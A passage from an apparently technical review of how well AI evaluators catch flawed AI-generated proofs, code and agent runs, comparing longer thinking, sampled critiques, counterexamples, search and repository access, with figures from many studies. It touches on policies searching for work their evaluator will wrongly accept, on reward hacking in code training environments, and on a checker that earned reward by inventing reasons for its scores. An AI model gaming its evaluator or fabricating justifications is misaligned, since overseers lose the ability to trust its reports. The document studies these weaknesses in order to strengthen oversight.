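A different voting rule catches more invalid solutions with the same samples. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) rejected a solution once the share of judgements against it passed a threshold, set so that the evaluator wrongly rejected at most 5% of valid solutions. With gpt-oss-120B on Hard2Verify problems, this raised the share of invalid solutions rejected from 54% for a single judgement to 69%, and the benefit levelled off as they added judgements. On harder problems, the same method rejected less than 40% of invalid solutions. Pandit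 and colleagues' result therefore holds for majority votes, but a tuned threshold does better.

Hard2Verify offers limited support for the claim that checking is easier than doing. When the three models marked their own solutions, the share of steps they judged correctly was usually higher than the share they had got right. But a model could match its own solving rate without checking anything, by accepting every step. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at catching errors in its own solutions than in those of the other two models. GPT-5 also found Gemini's errors the hardest to catch, so the difficulty lay at least partly in the errors themselves. All three models caught errors most easily in the work of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest solver.

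### What training has to supply

An evaluator can also fail to use extra thinking because nobody has trained it to judge. Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026), in *Aletheia*, a study unconnected with DeepMind's mathematics agent of the same name, examined this with small models that judge code without running it. Each question showed the evaluator two to five programs, exactly one of which was fully correct, and asked it to pick that one. Random guessing would succeed 32% of the time. The researchers trained models of three sizes by reinforcement learning and varied how many tokens of reasoning the models could write during training:

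| Size of evaluator | Up to 4,000 tokens | Up to 8,000 tokens | Up to 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 37.8% | 42.6% | 44.4% |
| 7 billion | 51.3% | 56.8% | 65.1% |
| 14 billion | 62.7% | 68.9% | 80.5% |

The smallest model gained little from the last doubling of the thinking budget, while the largest gained more from it than from the previous doubling. A model may need to be capable enough before it can use a long budget.

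Venkatkrishna and colleagues then gave the evaluators more compute at inference by drawing up to eight answers to each question and taking the most common one. This gave modest gains but never made up for weaker training. An evaluator trained only on its own correct verdicts did worse with eight answers than the fully trained one did with a single answer. Models trained to write only brief reasoning gained nothing from extra answers. *Aletheia* varied the length of thinking only through training, so its conclusion that inference compute cannot replace training applies directly to repeated judgements and only by implication to longer thinking.

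In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026), a model wrote eight programs for each competitive programming problem and then judged them to choose one. Raising the number of verdicts from one to eight lifted accuracy from about 43% to 48%, while perfect selection would have reached 54%. The researchers concluded that the main limit was the model's ability to tell right programs from wrong ones, not the number of verdicts.

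*Aletheia* tested evaluators far smaller than current leading models on short competition programs, and could not repeat its training runs to measure the variation between them. Its results still matter for an evaluator built from the policy, because training a model to write code does not automatically teach it to judge code. A copy of the policy with the same thinking budget can therefore be worse at judging code than at writing it. OpenAI gave its reviewer separate training for this reason, and found that the reviewer did better with the training than with repository access alone.

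However much they were trained, evaluators still had trouble with wrong programs that were nearly correct. The best 14-billion-parameter evaluator chose correctly 88% of the time when the wrong programs passed fewer than half of the tests, but only 67% of the time when they passed 70 to 90%. When a policy selects its submission from many attempts, the wrong answers its evaluator sees will mostly be nearly correct.

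### Where extra thinking stops helping

Thinking longer helps most when an evaluator starts out weak at its task. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) measured how often AI judges agreed with human graders on whether olympiad proofs should pass. GPT-OSS-120B, which also improved a lot on Hard2Verify, rose from 72% agreement at minimal effort to 84% at its highest setting. The 72% is poor, since a judge that failed every proof would have scored about the same on a similar sample. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84.0% with about 2,400 tokens of reasoning per proof and the same with about 10,400, which cost four times as much. Ten of its 200 verdicts changed, but the gains and losses cancelled out. These judges had a correct solution to compare with, which left them less to work out, so an evaluator without one might keep improving with more reasoning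 before it levels off.

Thinking longer can also help less when the evaluator already has good instructions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested judges of AI-written clinical notes, whose task included noticing omissions. With one prompt, reasoning raised the judge's score from 0.546 to 0.669. With a carefully engineered prompt that already scored 0.635 without reasoning, the gain was only 0.013, which is indistinguishable from zero. This suggests that the gain with the first prompt came partly from making up for vague instructions.

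An evaluator can stop benefiting from more thinking while its error rate is still far too high. Opus 5.5 levelled off at a false acceptance rate of about 45%, or perhaps 35% if all the doubtful patches are set aside, but tasks that the policy gets right one time in ten need a rate of 0.5%. Its remaining errors came from reports that did not settle what a fix had to do, defects that it saw and excused, and defects that it never recognised, none of which depends only on how long it thinks. Opus at high effort took a median of 49 seconds and wrote fewer than 3,000 tokens, so its plateau covers a narrow range of budgets and is little evidence of what an evaluator could do with hours. None of the evaluators saw the policy's private reasoning, which some monitors also read.

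Evaluators can also struggle when they have more work to judge at once. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol judge an agent's work before the agent carried it out, and varied how much the judge assessed at once. On the shortest pieces, the judge separated good work from bad almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99 at both the highest and lowest effort. On pieces eight times as long, the AUROC was 0.66 at the highest effort and 0.65 at the lowest. The two runs were 13 days apart, so a change in the model could have hidden a small effect of effort. Still, the drop from 0.99 to 0.66 is far larger than the difference between effort levels at any length, and splitting the work into single steps helped the judge much more than thinking longer about the whole.

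## Can sampling many critiques and counterexamples close the gap?

A policy that makes many attempts and submits the best one is searching for work that its evaluator will accept. The evaluator can search too, for a reason to reject the work:

1. It samples several critiques of the same work, each from a fresh run of the model, so that they differ.
2. It tests each critique to find out whether the flaw is real.
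3. It keeps the most serious critique that survives, or combines all the survivors.
4. It rejects the work if a serious critique is left, and otherwise accepts it.

Sampling helps with flaws that a model notices only some of the time. Suppose one critique has a 20% chance of finding a given flaw and a 5% chance of wrongly faulting a sound answer. Ten independent critiques find the flaw 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰), but they also fault 40% of sound answers (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If a test keeps 95% of true critiques and 10% of false ones, the two rates for a single critique become 19% and 0.5%. Ten critiques then find the flaw 88% of the time and fault only 5% of sound answers.

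| Critiques sampled | Flaw found, no test | Sound answer faulted, no test | Flaw found, with test | Sound answer faulted, with test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 19% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 89% | 40% | 88% | 5% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 79% | 99.8% | 14% |
| 100 | Almost always | 99% | Almost always | 39% |

Sampling more critiques cannot catch flaws that the model can never detect. If these make up a fifth of all flaws, the evaluator catches at most 80% of wrong answers, while its false alarms increase with every critique. With the test in place, acceptance after ten critiques multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 3.2. This multiplier peaks at about 4.3 with 24 critiques and falls to 3.0 with 100.

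Real evaluators can also have false alarm rates well above 5%. *FinVerBench (2026)* asked models to find errors in financial statements, and nine of its fourteen complete runs flagged 95 to 100% of the clean statements. Claude Sonnet 4 made no mistakes on the same kind of task, so the problem lay with particular models and prompts. Sampling more critiques doesn't help an evaluator that faults nearly everything until it has a good way to test them.

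### Testing a critique by running code

The easiest critique to test is a counterexample, an input on which a program gives the wrong output, because one run shows whether it is valid. Finding one can be much harder. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 324 wrong programs that people had submitted to programming contests. A model saw the problem and the wrong program and had to write code that produced an input on which the program failed. The researchers checked that input by comparing the wrong program's output with a correct program's. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, succeeded on about 9% of the programs, although its contest rating implied that it could solve 49% of the problems itself. Showing it a correct solution hardly helped.

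Sinha and colleagues chose difficult cases, preferring programs that had passed all the organisers' tests before another contestant broke them. They also removed 58 of 403 programs because a random input generator broke them within a minute, without looking at the program. An evaluator should therefore try random inputs first, since they take almost no compute and broke 14% of these programs. *Goedel-Code-Prover (2026)*, a system that proves programs correct, uses an automatic tester of this kind, which refuted 47 of 427 tasks across three benchmarks.

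The 9% figure is for models from early 2025, and newer ones search far better. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs (2026)* gave models 200 randomly chosen mathematical conjectures, and in three passes they proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. A reviewing model accepted 80 to 85% of the results from the first two passes and all of those from the third. These rates are encouraging only if the reviewer would have rejected wrong results, which acceptance rates can't show. *Learning to Disprove (2026)* avoids relying on a reviewing model by having one model propose a counterexample and another write a formal proof that it works, which the proof assistant Lean then checks.

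Outside contests and formal mathematics, the evaluator usually has no correct program to compare with. It has to work out the expected output itself, which amounts to writing a test, and model-written tests are often wrong. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments (2026)*, 65 of 105 generated tests failed on code known to be correct. The researchers examined six of the failures and found a concrete bug in each test, such as a wrong import path or a check that reversed the function's documented behaviour. If a test fails on correct code 62% of the time, its failure multiplies the odds that the code is wrong by at most 1.6, even if it always fails on wrong code.

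Reading the tests was a poor substitute for running them. A judging model decided 92 times that a generated test would catch a known bad program. Running the code settled 61 of those cases, and the judge was right in 31 of the 61.

Developers can filter generated tests, but the usual filters remove some of the tests that an evaluator needs. *Who Verifies the Builder? (2026)* describes a tool at Meta that keeps a test only if it builds, passes reliably and runs code that earlier tests did not reach. Most candidates fail at least one of these conditions. This filter would discard a test that exposes an existing bug, because that test would not pass. It therefore suits a team protecting working code from future changes better than an evaluator judging new code. Another Meta system plants faults of a chosen kind in a program and generates tests that catch them, which shows that each test can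 detect at least one fault.

Generated tests also tend to check for a program's old behaviour. *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution (2026)* changed the behaviour of programs and asked models for new tests. More than 99% of the tests that failed on the changed program passed on the original. This tendency would help in the export example, because a test that checked for the old record order would fail on the agent's change and lead the evaluator towards the billing script. If the company had asked for a new order, the same failure would be a false alarm.

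### Asking people

People can also test critiques, as in Leike's codebase example. In Saunders and colleagues' summarisation experiments, people working alone found an average of 0.74 critiques per summary. They found 1.06 when given four critiques from the model and 1.31 when given eight, taking about six minutes in each case. To check that people were not just accepting the model's suggestions, the researchers asked the writers of the misleading summaries to judge the critiques of their own work. The writers considered 71% of the critiques valid when people had used the model's help and 73% when they had not.

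McAleese and colleagues ran their code critic on training answers, mostly not code, that one rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, they asked people to re-examine the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, people agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating, compared with 6% when a second rater looked at flawless-rated answers without a critique.

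When flaws are rare, people checking the flags quickly run out of time because most flags are false. Suppose 2% of 1,000 answers are flawed. The evaluator in the table with ten tested critiques flags about 18 of the 20 flawed answers and 48 of the 980 sound ones, so roughly one flag in four is correct. *HALLMARK (2026)* found a similar pattern in tools that detect invented references in scientific papers. At a 2% rate of invented references, one in every six to ten flags from the best tools was correct, compared with fewer than one in 35 from the most aggressive.

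### Training or prompting a second model to judge

A second model, which can be a copy of the one that wrote the critiques, can test thousands of them with little compute. *AndroidFlux (2026)* used one Gemini model in two roles to locate the first mistake in records of agents operating a phone. The first pass proposed errors, and the second checked each one against what the screen showed afterwards. This check raised the share of reported errors that were real from 87.2% to 90.8%, while the share of real errors found stayed about the same.

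*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking (2026)* gives figures for the earlier calculation. Automatic checkers had flagged 55 possible defects in formal mathematics problems, of which 41 were known to be real. GPT-5.2 kept 34 of the real ones (83%) and 3 of the 14 false ones (21%), compared with 95% and 10% in the worked example. An evaluator with this filter and ten critiques would find the flaw 84% of the time and fault 10% of sound answers, which is still far better than no test. DeepSeek-V3, an older model, kept all 55 flags.

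The calculation treats the filter's mistakes as unrelated to the critic's. If one model does both jobs, whatever led it to invent a flaw when writing the critique may also lead it to accept that flaw when filtering.

### Force Sampling Beam Search

McAleese and colleagues built a search of this kind into CriticGPT, OpenAI's code critic of 2024, and called it Force Sampling Beam Search. A CriticGPT critique consists of quotations from the code, each followed by a comment. The search used a reward model, trained on people's rankings of critiques, as its test:

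1. Put the mark that opens a quotation at the end of the critique so far, which forces the model to pick out a piece of code and criticise it. Sample four continuations.
2. Score all four with the reward model and keep the best two.
3. Remove the sign that the critique has ended, add the quotation mark again, and sample four continuations of each.
4. Continue until there have been four rounds, which produces 28 critiques in total.
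5. Choose the critique with the highest value of: reward score + length bonus × number of quotations.

The length bonus sets how many problems the critic reports. McAleese and colleagues tried four values, which gave an average of two to five quotations per critique. Longer critiques were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an invented one or a trivial complaint. Without the search, CriticGPT wrote short, accurate critiques that sometimes missed more than those of ordinary ChatGPT. The search let the researchers adjust this balance without retraining the critic. They did not know which balance was best for training a policy, because testing each one would have required its own round of data collection and training. Teams of a person and CriticGPT did better than any setting of the search alone, because people deleted many of the bad comments.

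In an appendix, McAleese and colleagues report that critiques did not significantly help people choose between two solutions to a hard programming problem. The researchers had sampled a large number of solutions to get pairs in which one passed the hidden tests and the other did not. People had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running any code. The researchers suspected that critiques didn't help because of the gap between the compute used to find the solutions and the compute used to write the critiques. Evaluator-side search is meant to close this gap, but the experiment did not test whether it does, because the critic was an early version without search. The researchers also did not study in depth how more compute affects the critic.

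### Flaws a model detects but does not describe

Sampling more critiques can only bring out what the model is able to put into words. Saunders and colleagues tried to measure how much it leaves unsaid by comparing three abilities:

- **Generation (G):** the average quality of one answer.
- **Discrimination (D):** the quality of the better of two answers, when the model chooses by rating whether each has a flaw.
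- **Critique (C):** the quality of the better of two answers, when the choice depends on how serious a critique of each is.

The differences between G, D and C are called the generator-discriminator-critique gaps. If D exceeds G, the model can identify its own poor answers. If C exceeds G, its critiques are useful for choosing between answers. The gap between D and C bears on the last premise of the shared-weights argument, that an evaluator able to detect a flaw can report it. If D exceeds C, the model detects flaws that its critiques don't convey.

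The comparison favors critiques. For C, a person checked whether each critique was valid and how serious it was, or, on the artificial tasks, a program that knew the right answer did. The model could therefore get credit for a low-confidence critique that happened to be right, so C included a little search against the truth. D used only the model's own rating. Saunders and colleagues noted that this advantage is real when a person takes part in the evaluation, and that it should shrink as models get better at judging critiques themselves.

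Even with this help, critiques did worse than discrimination on summaries, by about the same margin for models of every size. They also did worse on 3-SAT, a puzzle about satisfying logical conditions. They did better than discrimination on addition and multiple-choice reading questions, which the researchers thought was probably due to the outside check.

Sampling more critiques narrowed the gap on summaries without closing it. Showing people eight critiques worked better than showing them only the one the model rated highest, but neither matched discrimination, where the model rates each summary directly. In a test without people, the model chose between an honest and a misleading summary by its own rating of its best critique. Accuracy rose with the number of critiques but levelled off below the accuracy of direct rating.

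They also tested whether critiques were a good use of compute. A model that sampled critiques, picked the best and used it to rewrite its answer did about as well as one that sampled eight new answers and kept the best. Sampling eight direct rewrites, with no critique, seemed to do better than either, so refining through critiques may not be the best method at equal compute. This result is about improving answers, but a person deciding whether to accept an answer still needs to know what is wrong with it, and a better rewrite does not provide that.

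These models answered without reasoning first, and later results are more mixed. McAleese and colleagues trained GPT-4-sized models to tell whether someone had planted a bug in a program. On the 10% of cases where the largest model was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. Critiques and yes-or-no ratings can evidently each catch problems the other misses, so an evaluator has reason to use both.

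### DeepSeekMath-V2

By late 2025, a company had built a system in which the evaluator's search was much larger than the policy's. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language and checks them without a reference solution. The same weights do both jobs. For a hard problem, the procedure is:

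1. Write 64 proofs and check each one 64 times, which makes 4,096 checks. Each check lists the problems found and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1.
2. Keep the 64 proofs with the highest average scores. Pair each with eight of its checks, preferring those that found a problem.
3. Write a new proof from each of the 512 pairs and add them to the pool.
4. Repeat up to 16 times, or stop when a proof passes all 64 checks.

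Human experts marked the final proofs. The system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam undergraduate competition, where the best human score was 90. Its proofs for the problems it fully solved passed all 64 checks. On the other problems, it usually identified the real faults in its own proofs.

Requiring a proof to pass all 64 checks works only if the checker rarely invents faults. If it wrongly faulted a sound proof 1% of the time, that proof would pass all 64 checks only 53% of the time, and at 5%, only 4% of the time. Shao and colleagues first trained the checker to predict the scores that experts gave. But it could earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right low score and making up the reason. To prevent this, they trained a "meta-verifier", a model that checks whether the reported problems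 exist and justify the score, and made its rating part of the checker's reward. The average quality of the checks rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. The meta-verifier supplied those quality ratings, so they are weaker evidence than the experts' scores.

Shao and colleagues also used the search to train a better checker. For each new proof, they sampled many checks and had the meta-verifier vote on every problem reported. They gave the proof the lowest score any check had assigned if enough checks supporting that score survived the vote, gave it full marks if no check found a genuine problem, and set aside unclear cases. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human marking entirely. It relies on the assumption that confirming a reported problem is easier than finding one. If none of the sampled checks finds the flaw in a proof, that proof enters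 the training data labeled as correct.

The separate training was necessary because ordinary self-checking failed. When asked to write and assess a proof in one response, the proof writer tended to rate it correct even where the trained checker easily found faults.

### Rejecting on a single objection

DeepSeekMath-V2 uses a lot of compute on easy cases because it checks an obviously broken proof as many times as a good one. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) looks for a search that needs less compute. Its evaluator rejects a proof if any check finds an error. Taking a majority vote over the same checks hardly improved on a single check, as with the parallel samples on Hard2Verify.

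In the best version of this method, the evaluator checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error, so it makes at most seven checks. On 300 graded olympiad solutions, this raised the share of wrong proofs that GPT-5-mini rejected from about 68% to 84%, but lowered the share of correct proofs that it accepted from 92% to 86%.

Some of those extra false alarms were real errors that the human graders had missed. Huang and colleagues read a sample of them for four models and sorted them by whether the objection was valid:

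| Evaluator | Serious error | Minor or fixable error | Baseless objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

The researchers did the sorting themselves, on at most 20 cases per model, but the gap between the large models and the small one is so wide that it is probably real. A strong evaluator can reject on one objection because its objections are usually right, while a weak evaluator using the same rule would reject far too much.

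On the 2025 olympiad, Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 out of 42 when it answered directly, 17 when it revised its proofs after 12 parallel checks of the whole proof, and 22 when the checks went from the whole proof to its parts. The two revision procedures used about ten and eight times as many tokens, respectively, as answering directly. With six problems and one run of each, the ranking could easily change.

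### When the evaluator's search beats the policy's

Suppose every critique has the same chance q of noticing a flaw. A wrong attempt survives n critiques with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so if the policy makes N wrong attempts, the average number that could get past the evaluator is

N(1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 0.2, the evaluator needs 21 critiques to keep this below 0.01 when the policy makes one attempt, 42 when it makes 100, and 62 when it makes 10,000. So when the policy makes 10,000 times as many attempts, the evaluator needs only about three times as many critiques of the attempt that the policy submits.

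Subtle flaws reduce this advantage, because each critique is less likely to detect them. If each check has a 1 in 20 chance of detecting a flaw, the flaw has a 4% chance of passing all 64 checks. If the policy writes 64 proofs with such flaws, there is a 91% chance that at least one passes every check.

The advantage shrinks further when flaws vary in how easy they are to notice. A policy that filters its attempts will submit the ones whose flaws its evaluator is worst at seeing. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, worked out the effect of repeating one evaluator's check and accepting an answer only if it passes every time. Wrong answers that survive the early checks are mostly those that fool this evaluator, so later checks remove fewer and fewer of them. In his example, half of all answers are right, the evaluator accepts 30% of wrong ones on average,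 and two of its verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3:

| Checks passed | Share of accepted answers that are right, if checks were independent | Share when they are correlated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

These numbers come from a formula, not from tests of real models. Under the same assumptions, offsetting 100 times as many wrong attempts takes roughly 17 times as many checks, compared with only about twice as many if the checks were independent. Han also showed that when some correct answers regularly look wrong to the evaluator, more checks can eventually lower the share of accepted answers that are right.

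A developer can estimate the correlation by running the evaluator twice on the policy's own wrong answers rather than on planted errors or another model's mistakes. Han cites an experiment on 14 open models in which the models missed 64.5% of their own errors when checking their work, but caught the same errors when they appeared to come from someone else.

*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots (2026)* distinguishes evaluators that miss flaws because they share the policy's failings from those that miss flaws because they are weaker than the policy. *Variation in Verification (2025)* paired 15 evaluators with 15 generators and found evidence of the second cause. Weak generators contradicted themselves, which evaluators detected, but strong ones made an early mistake and reasoned consistently from it, so their wrong answers looked sound.

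To find out whether an evaluator misses more mistakes when it shares weights with the model it judges, a developer has to compare how often it accepts its own mistakes and other models' mistakes, since a lenient evaluator accepts both. *Verification Mirage (2026)* made this comparison on questions about medical images by having every model judge its own and every other model's wrong answers without knowing which model wrote them.

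Han advises varying the evaluators instead of adding checks. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios? (2026)* found that the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. A different model may therefore catch errors that a copy of the policy misses, but using one gives up the knowledge that the shared-weights argument depends on. Han also cites a study in which nine leading judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent votes. Variety may also help less with flaws that are hard for everyone to detect. *Critical or Compliant? (2025)* found that missing steps were the hardest errors in a chain of reasoning for both people and models to detect.

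He also suggests changing the evidence the evaluator sees, which is possible even when the evaluator has the policy's own weights. In the export example, the evaluator would open the repository, because copies that read only the 140-line change would miss the billing script, however many were sampled.

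## What does an evaluator miss without the policy's tools and data?

Thinking longer and sampling more critiques help an evaluator make better use of the material it has. In the export example, the evaluator still lacks three things the coding agent had: the contents of the files that only the agent read, the ability to run the code, and access to the state of the world after the run. The agent may have changed settings, files or a database, and the 140-line change shows only its edits to the code.

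Extra compute cannot make up for missing evidence. Suppose a share s of flawed changes look exactly like sound ones in the material the evaluator receives. If the evaluator accepts sound changes at a rate a, it accepts these flawed ones at the same rate. Its false acceptance rate is then at least s × a, so acceptance multiplies the odds that a change is right by at most 1/s. If s is 10%, the limit is 10. On tasks that the policy gets right one time in ten, acceptance must multiply the odds by at least 171 for 95% of accepted changes to be right, so s can be at most about 0.6%.

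*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes the ordinary AI judge as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), whose verdict ŷ depends only on the work x and the context C it is given. An agentic judge instead chooses a check, observes the result, updates its notes and chooses the next check. It bases its verdict on the final notes. The survey's definition of an agentic judge excludes one that only repeats its overall scoring and takes a vote.

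### Facts that the policy looked up

In several 2024 experiments on debate, AI debaters could read a story that the judge could not. This simulated a gap in expertise. The judge answered a question about the story using the debaters' arguments and quotations, and did better with a debate than with no help. Later experiments let the evaluator look things up.

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2025), in *SAGE*, had three models answer factual questions and then judge the answers, including their own. Each model judged once from memory and once with web search, where it wrote a query, summarised up to three results, noted what was still missing and searched again. Three graduate researchers marked the same answers against a reference. The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

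When GPT-4o mini judged its own answers from memory, its agreement with the researchers (kappa) was 0.38 on both HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts, and AmbigQA, whose questions are ambiguous. With search, kappa was 0.70 on HotpotQA and 0.91 on AmbigQA. Judges without search erred mostly by accepting wrong answers. Badshah and colleagues noted that a model could answer a question correctly and still accept a contradictory answer when judging, so it did not always use the knowledge in its weights.

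Search helped most on questions the model was least likely to be able to answer from training alone. On FreshQA, which includes facts that change over time, GPT-4o mini agreed with a grader that had the reference answers 59% of the time without search and 78% with it. On TriviaQA, agreement was 86% with or without search. Newer models can answer more questions without search, but no model's training covers events that happened after it ended.

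Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OpenReward*, tested the information gap on longer answers. They had a model answer each question twice, with and without the source document, and asked evaluators to pick the better answer. They counted the answer written with the document as correct, so guessing would score 50%.

| Evaluator | From memory | With search tools |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 51.3% | 53.0% |
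| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.6% | 56.5% |
| GPT-4o | 54.1% | 62.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 58.3% | 63.2% |
| Two 7-billion-parameter models trained on the same 27,000 pairs | 68.0% | 91.3% |

The averages combine very different results across subjects. Without tools, the four large models chose correctly 70 to 75% of the time on Wikipedia questions, but none got above about 51% on scientific or medical ones. Giving them tools raised their averages by 2 to 9 points, while training a much smaller model to use tools had a far larger effect. The trained model's 91% probably overstates how well such training works elsewhere, because the test pairs came from the same process as the training pairs. On RewardBench, a general benchmark of paired responses, it scored 77.7%, slightly below the 78.5% of a similar-sized model without tools.

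You et al. compared judges on three benchmarks of paired responses, including RewardBench, and found that judges using tools or several cooperating agents had no consistent advantage over judges trained only to reason. On JudgeBench, the best of each kind scored 66.7% and 67.7%. A judge can often choose between the finished responses in these benchmarks by reading them carefully, so the comparison is weak evidence about cases where the decisive fact is outside the responses.

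An evaluator can also find the right source and still reach the wrong verdict. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) traces the evidence for 293 claims through a fact-checker built on one open model with 9 billion parameters. The system searched small stores of relevant passages, and a single search gave the model the complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. More elaborate search procedures made two to nine times as many model calls with no consistent gain. The single-search system answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence settled, although the model had all the evidence for 33 of them. The model declined to decide on 15 of those 33. It did decide on the other 18, but the system's safeguards overturned its verdicts. In one of those 18 cases, the model correctly reasoned that a claim about Labor Day was false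 but entered "supported" as its verdict.

Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points when the researchers switched to the full collections, including about twenty million Wikipedia passages. None of the more elaborate procedures recovered the loss. Search tools therefore don't guarantee that an evaluator will find what the policy may have spent hours finding.

When judging a long research report, the evaluator also has to choose which sources to read. If it opens only the ones the policy cited, it can catch a misquotation but can't tell that the policy left out an important source. The fact-checking agent in *DeepResearchEval* (2026) searches the web for evidence on each statement instead of relying on the citations. A developer can easily give an evaluator the same search tools as the policy. In *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025), the verifier uses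 the same tools and framework as the search agent, and only the prompt differs.

Human experts also struggle to check claims in research reports. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) hid claims with known answers among claims from such reports. PhD-level specialists working unassisted judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. When they acted as auditors instead, their accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds. Researchers who score AI evaluators against a single round of expert labels may therefore count some correct verdicts as errors.

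### Reading the code and running it

Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI had experienced engineers assess code-review comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. When GPT-5 saw only the changed lines, it found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. With the whole repository and the means to run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. A reviewer that can open the surrounding code can discover a conflict there, or find that the error it suspects cannot happen. Sampling more critiques, by contrast, usually increases both catches and false alarms.

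The reviewer received both kinds of access together, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed. The engineers' marks are also uncertain. In a talk about the project, Trębacz said it is hard to judge a comment on code one is not responsible for. She had several times dismissed a comment on her own code and realised only after an hour's work that it was right.

*Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) isolated the effect of reading by letting a verifier explore a repository but not run its code. The verifier saw 200 patches that an AI agent had written for real bug reports, half of them correct, along with the official fixes. It had to judge whether each patch would produce the same test results as the official fix.

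| What the verifier did | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Answered in one call, from the report and the patches | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| Answered in one call, with the full text of the changed files | 82.0% | 87.5% |
| Explored the repository | 84.5% | 87.0% |
| Explored the repository and filled in a structured argument | 91.5% | 93.0% |

Exploring helped Sonnet by 4.5 points and Opus by one point, or two patches out of 200. The larger gain came from the structured argument template, which required the verifier to state what each patch changed and trace every relevant test through the code before drawing a conclusion. This raised the number of steps from about 20 to about 40. Ugare and Chandra did not try the template without exploration on these patches, so the gain may depend on having both.

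One of their examples shows how a verifier can fail even with access to the repository. Two patches to Django were meant to print a year as two digits, and one of them called a function named format. The verifier assumed that this was Python's standard function and concluded that the patches did the same thing. But the file being changed defined its own format function, which expects a date and crashes when it receives a number. The verifier could have found this with one search, and it did search when it had to give a structured argument. Running the patch would also have exposed the crash.

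Even the best verifier sometimes stopped tracing too early, or guessed what an outside library did from its function names because it didn't have the source code. It also noticed real differences but dismissed them as irrelevant, just as Shen and colleagues' reviewers dismissed defects they had described. An ordinary code reviewer has no official fix to compare with, so it would probably be less accurate.

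*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) adds evidence that running checks helps. Its verifier breaks a finished task into claims, runs a check for each and keeps the results. On 445 runs from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of agent tasks, it agreed with the official results more often than the strongest AI judge in the comparison. In one case, the benchmark had rewarded a program that violated a condition stated in the task, and the verifier produced a counterexample that anyone could run.

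### What the run left behind

The record of an agent's run can look complete even when the result is wrong. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 516 agent runs on 155 tasks involving web research, files, databases and office software. Some judges only read the record, while others could use tools. For the file, database and office software tasks, the researchers repeated the agent's actions so that judges with tools could inspect the final state.

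The score was F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of approved runs that had succeeded) and recall (the share of successful runs that the judge approved). Tools raised GPT-5 mini's average from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. DeepSeek-V3.2 with tools beat every model that judged by reading alone, including Gemini 3 Pro at 75.1 and the full GPT-5 at 61.0. GPT-5 mini gained most on presentations, from 45.1 to 76.3, and least on databases, from 65.5 to 67.3.

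A judge that approved everything would score 66.7 on a set with equal numbers of successes and failures. The file and database tasks were roughly balanced in this way, and GPT-5 mini with tools scored only about 67 on them. Most judges that only read scored between 53 and 70 overall. Tools improved the scores, but not enough for a company to rely on the verdicts alone.

A developer can also use programs that inspect the final state. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides such checkers for 33 desktop applications. An AI agent wrote them, and they read saved files, browser data and other internal records. The researchers compared the checkers with an AI judge that read the evaluated agent's actions and chose which screenshots to examine. Human annotators agreed with the checkers on 113 of 120 tasks and with the AI judge on 95.

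The judge's mistakes often involved details that are tiny on screen. An agent might type two entries into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, or format the wrong selection. In command-line tasks, the decisive text had often scrolled out of view. A program that reads the cell or the saved file avoids these problems.

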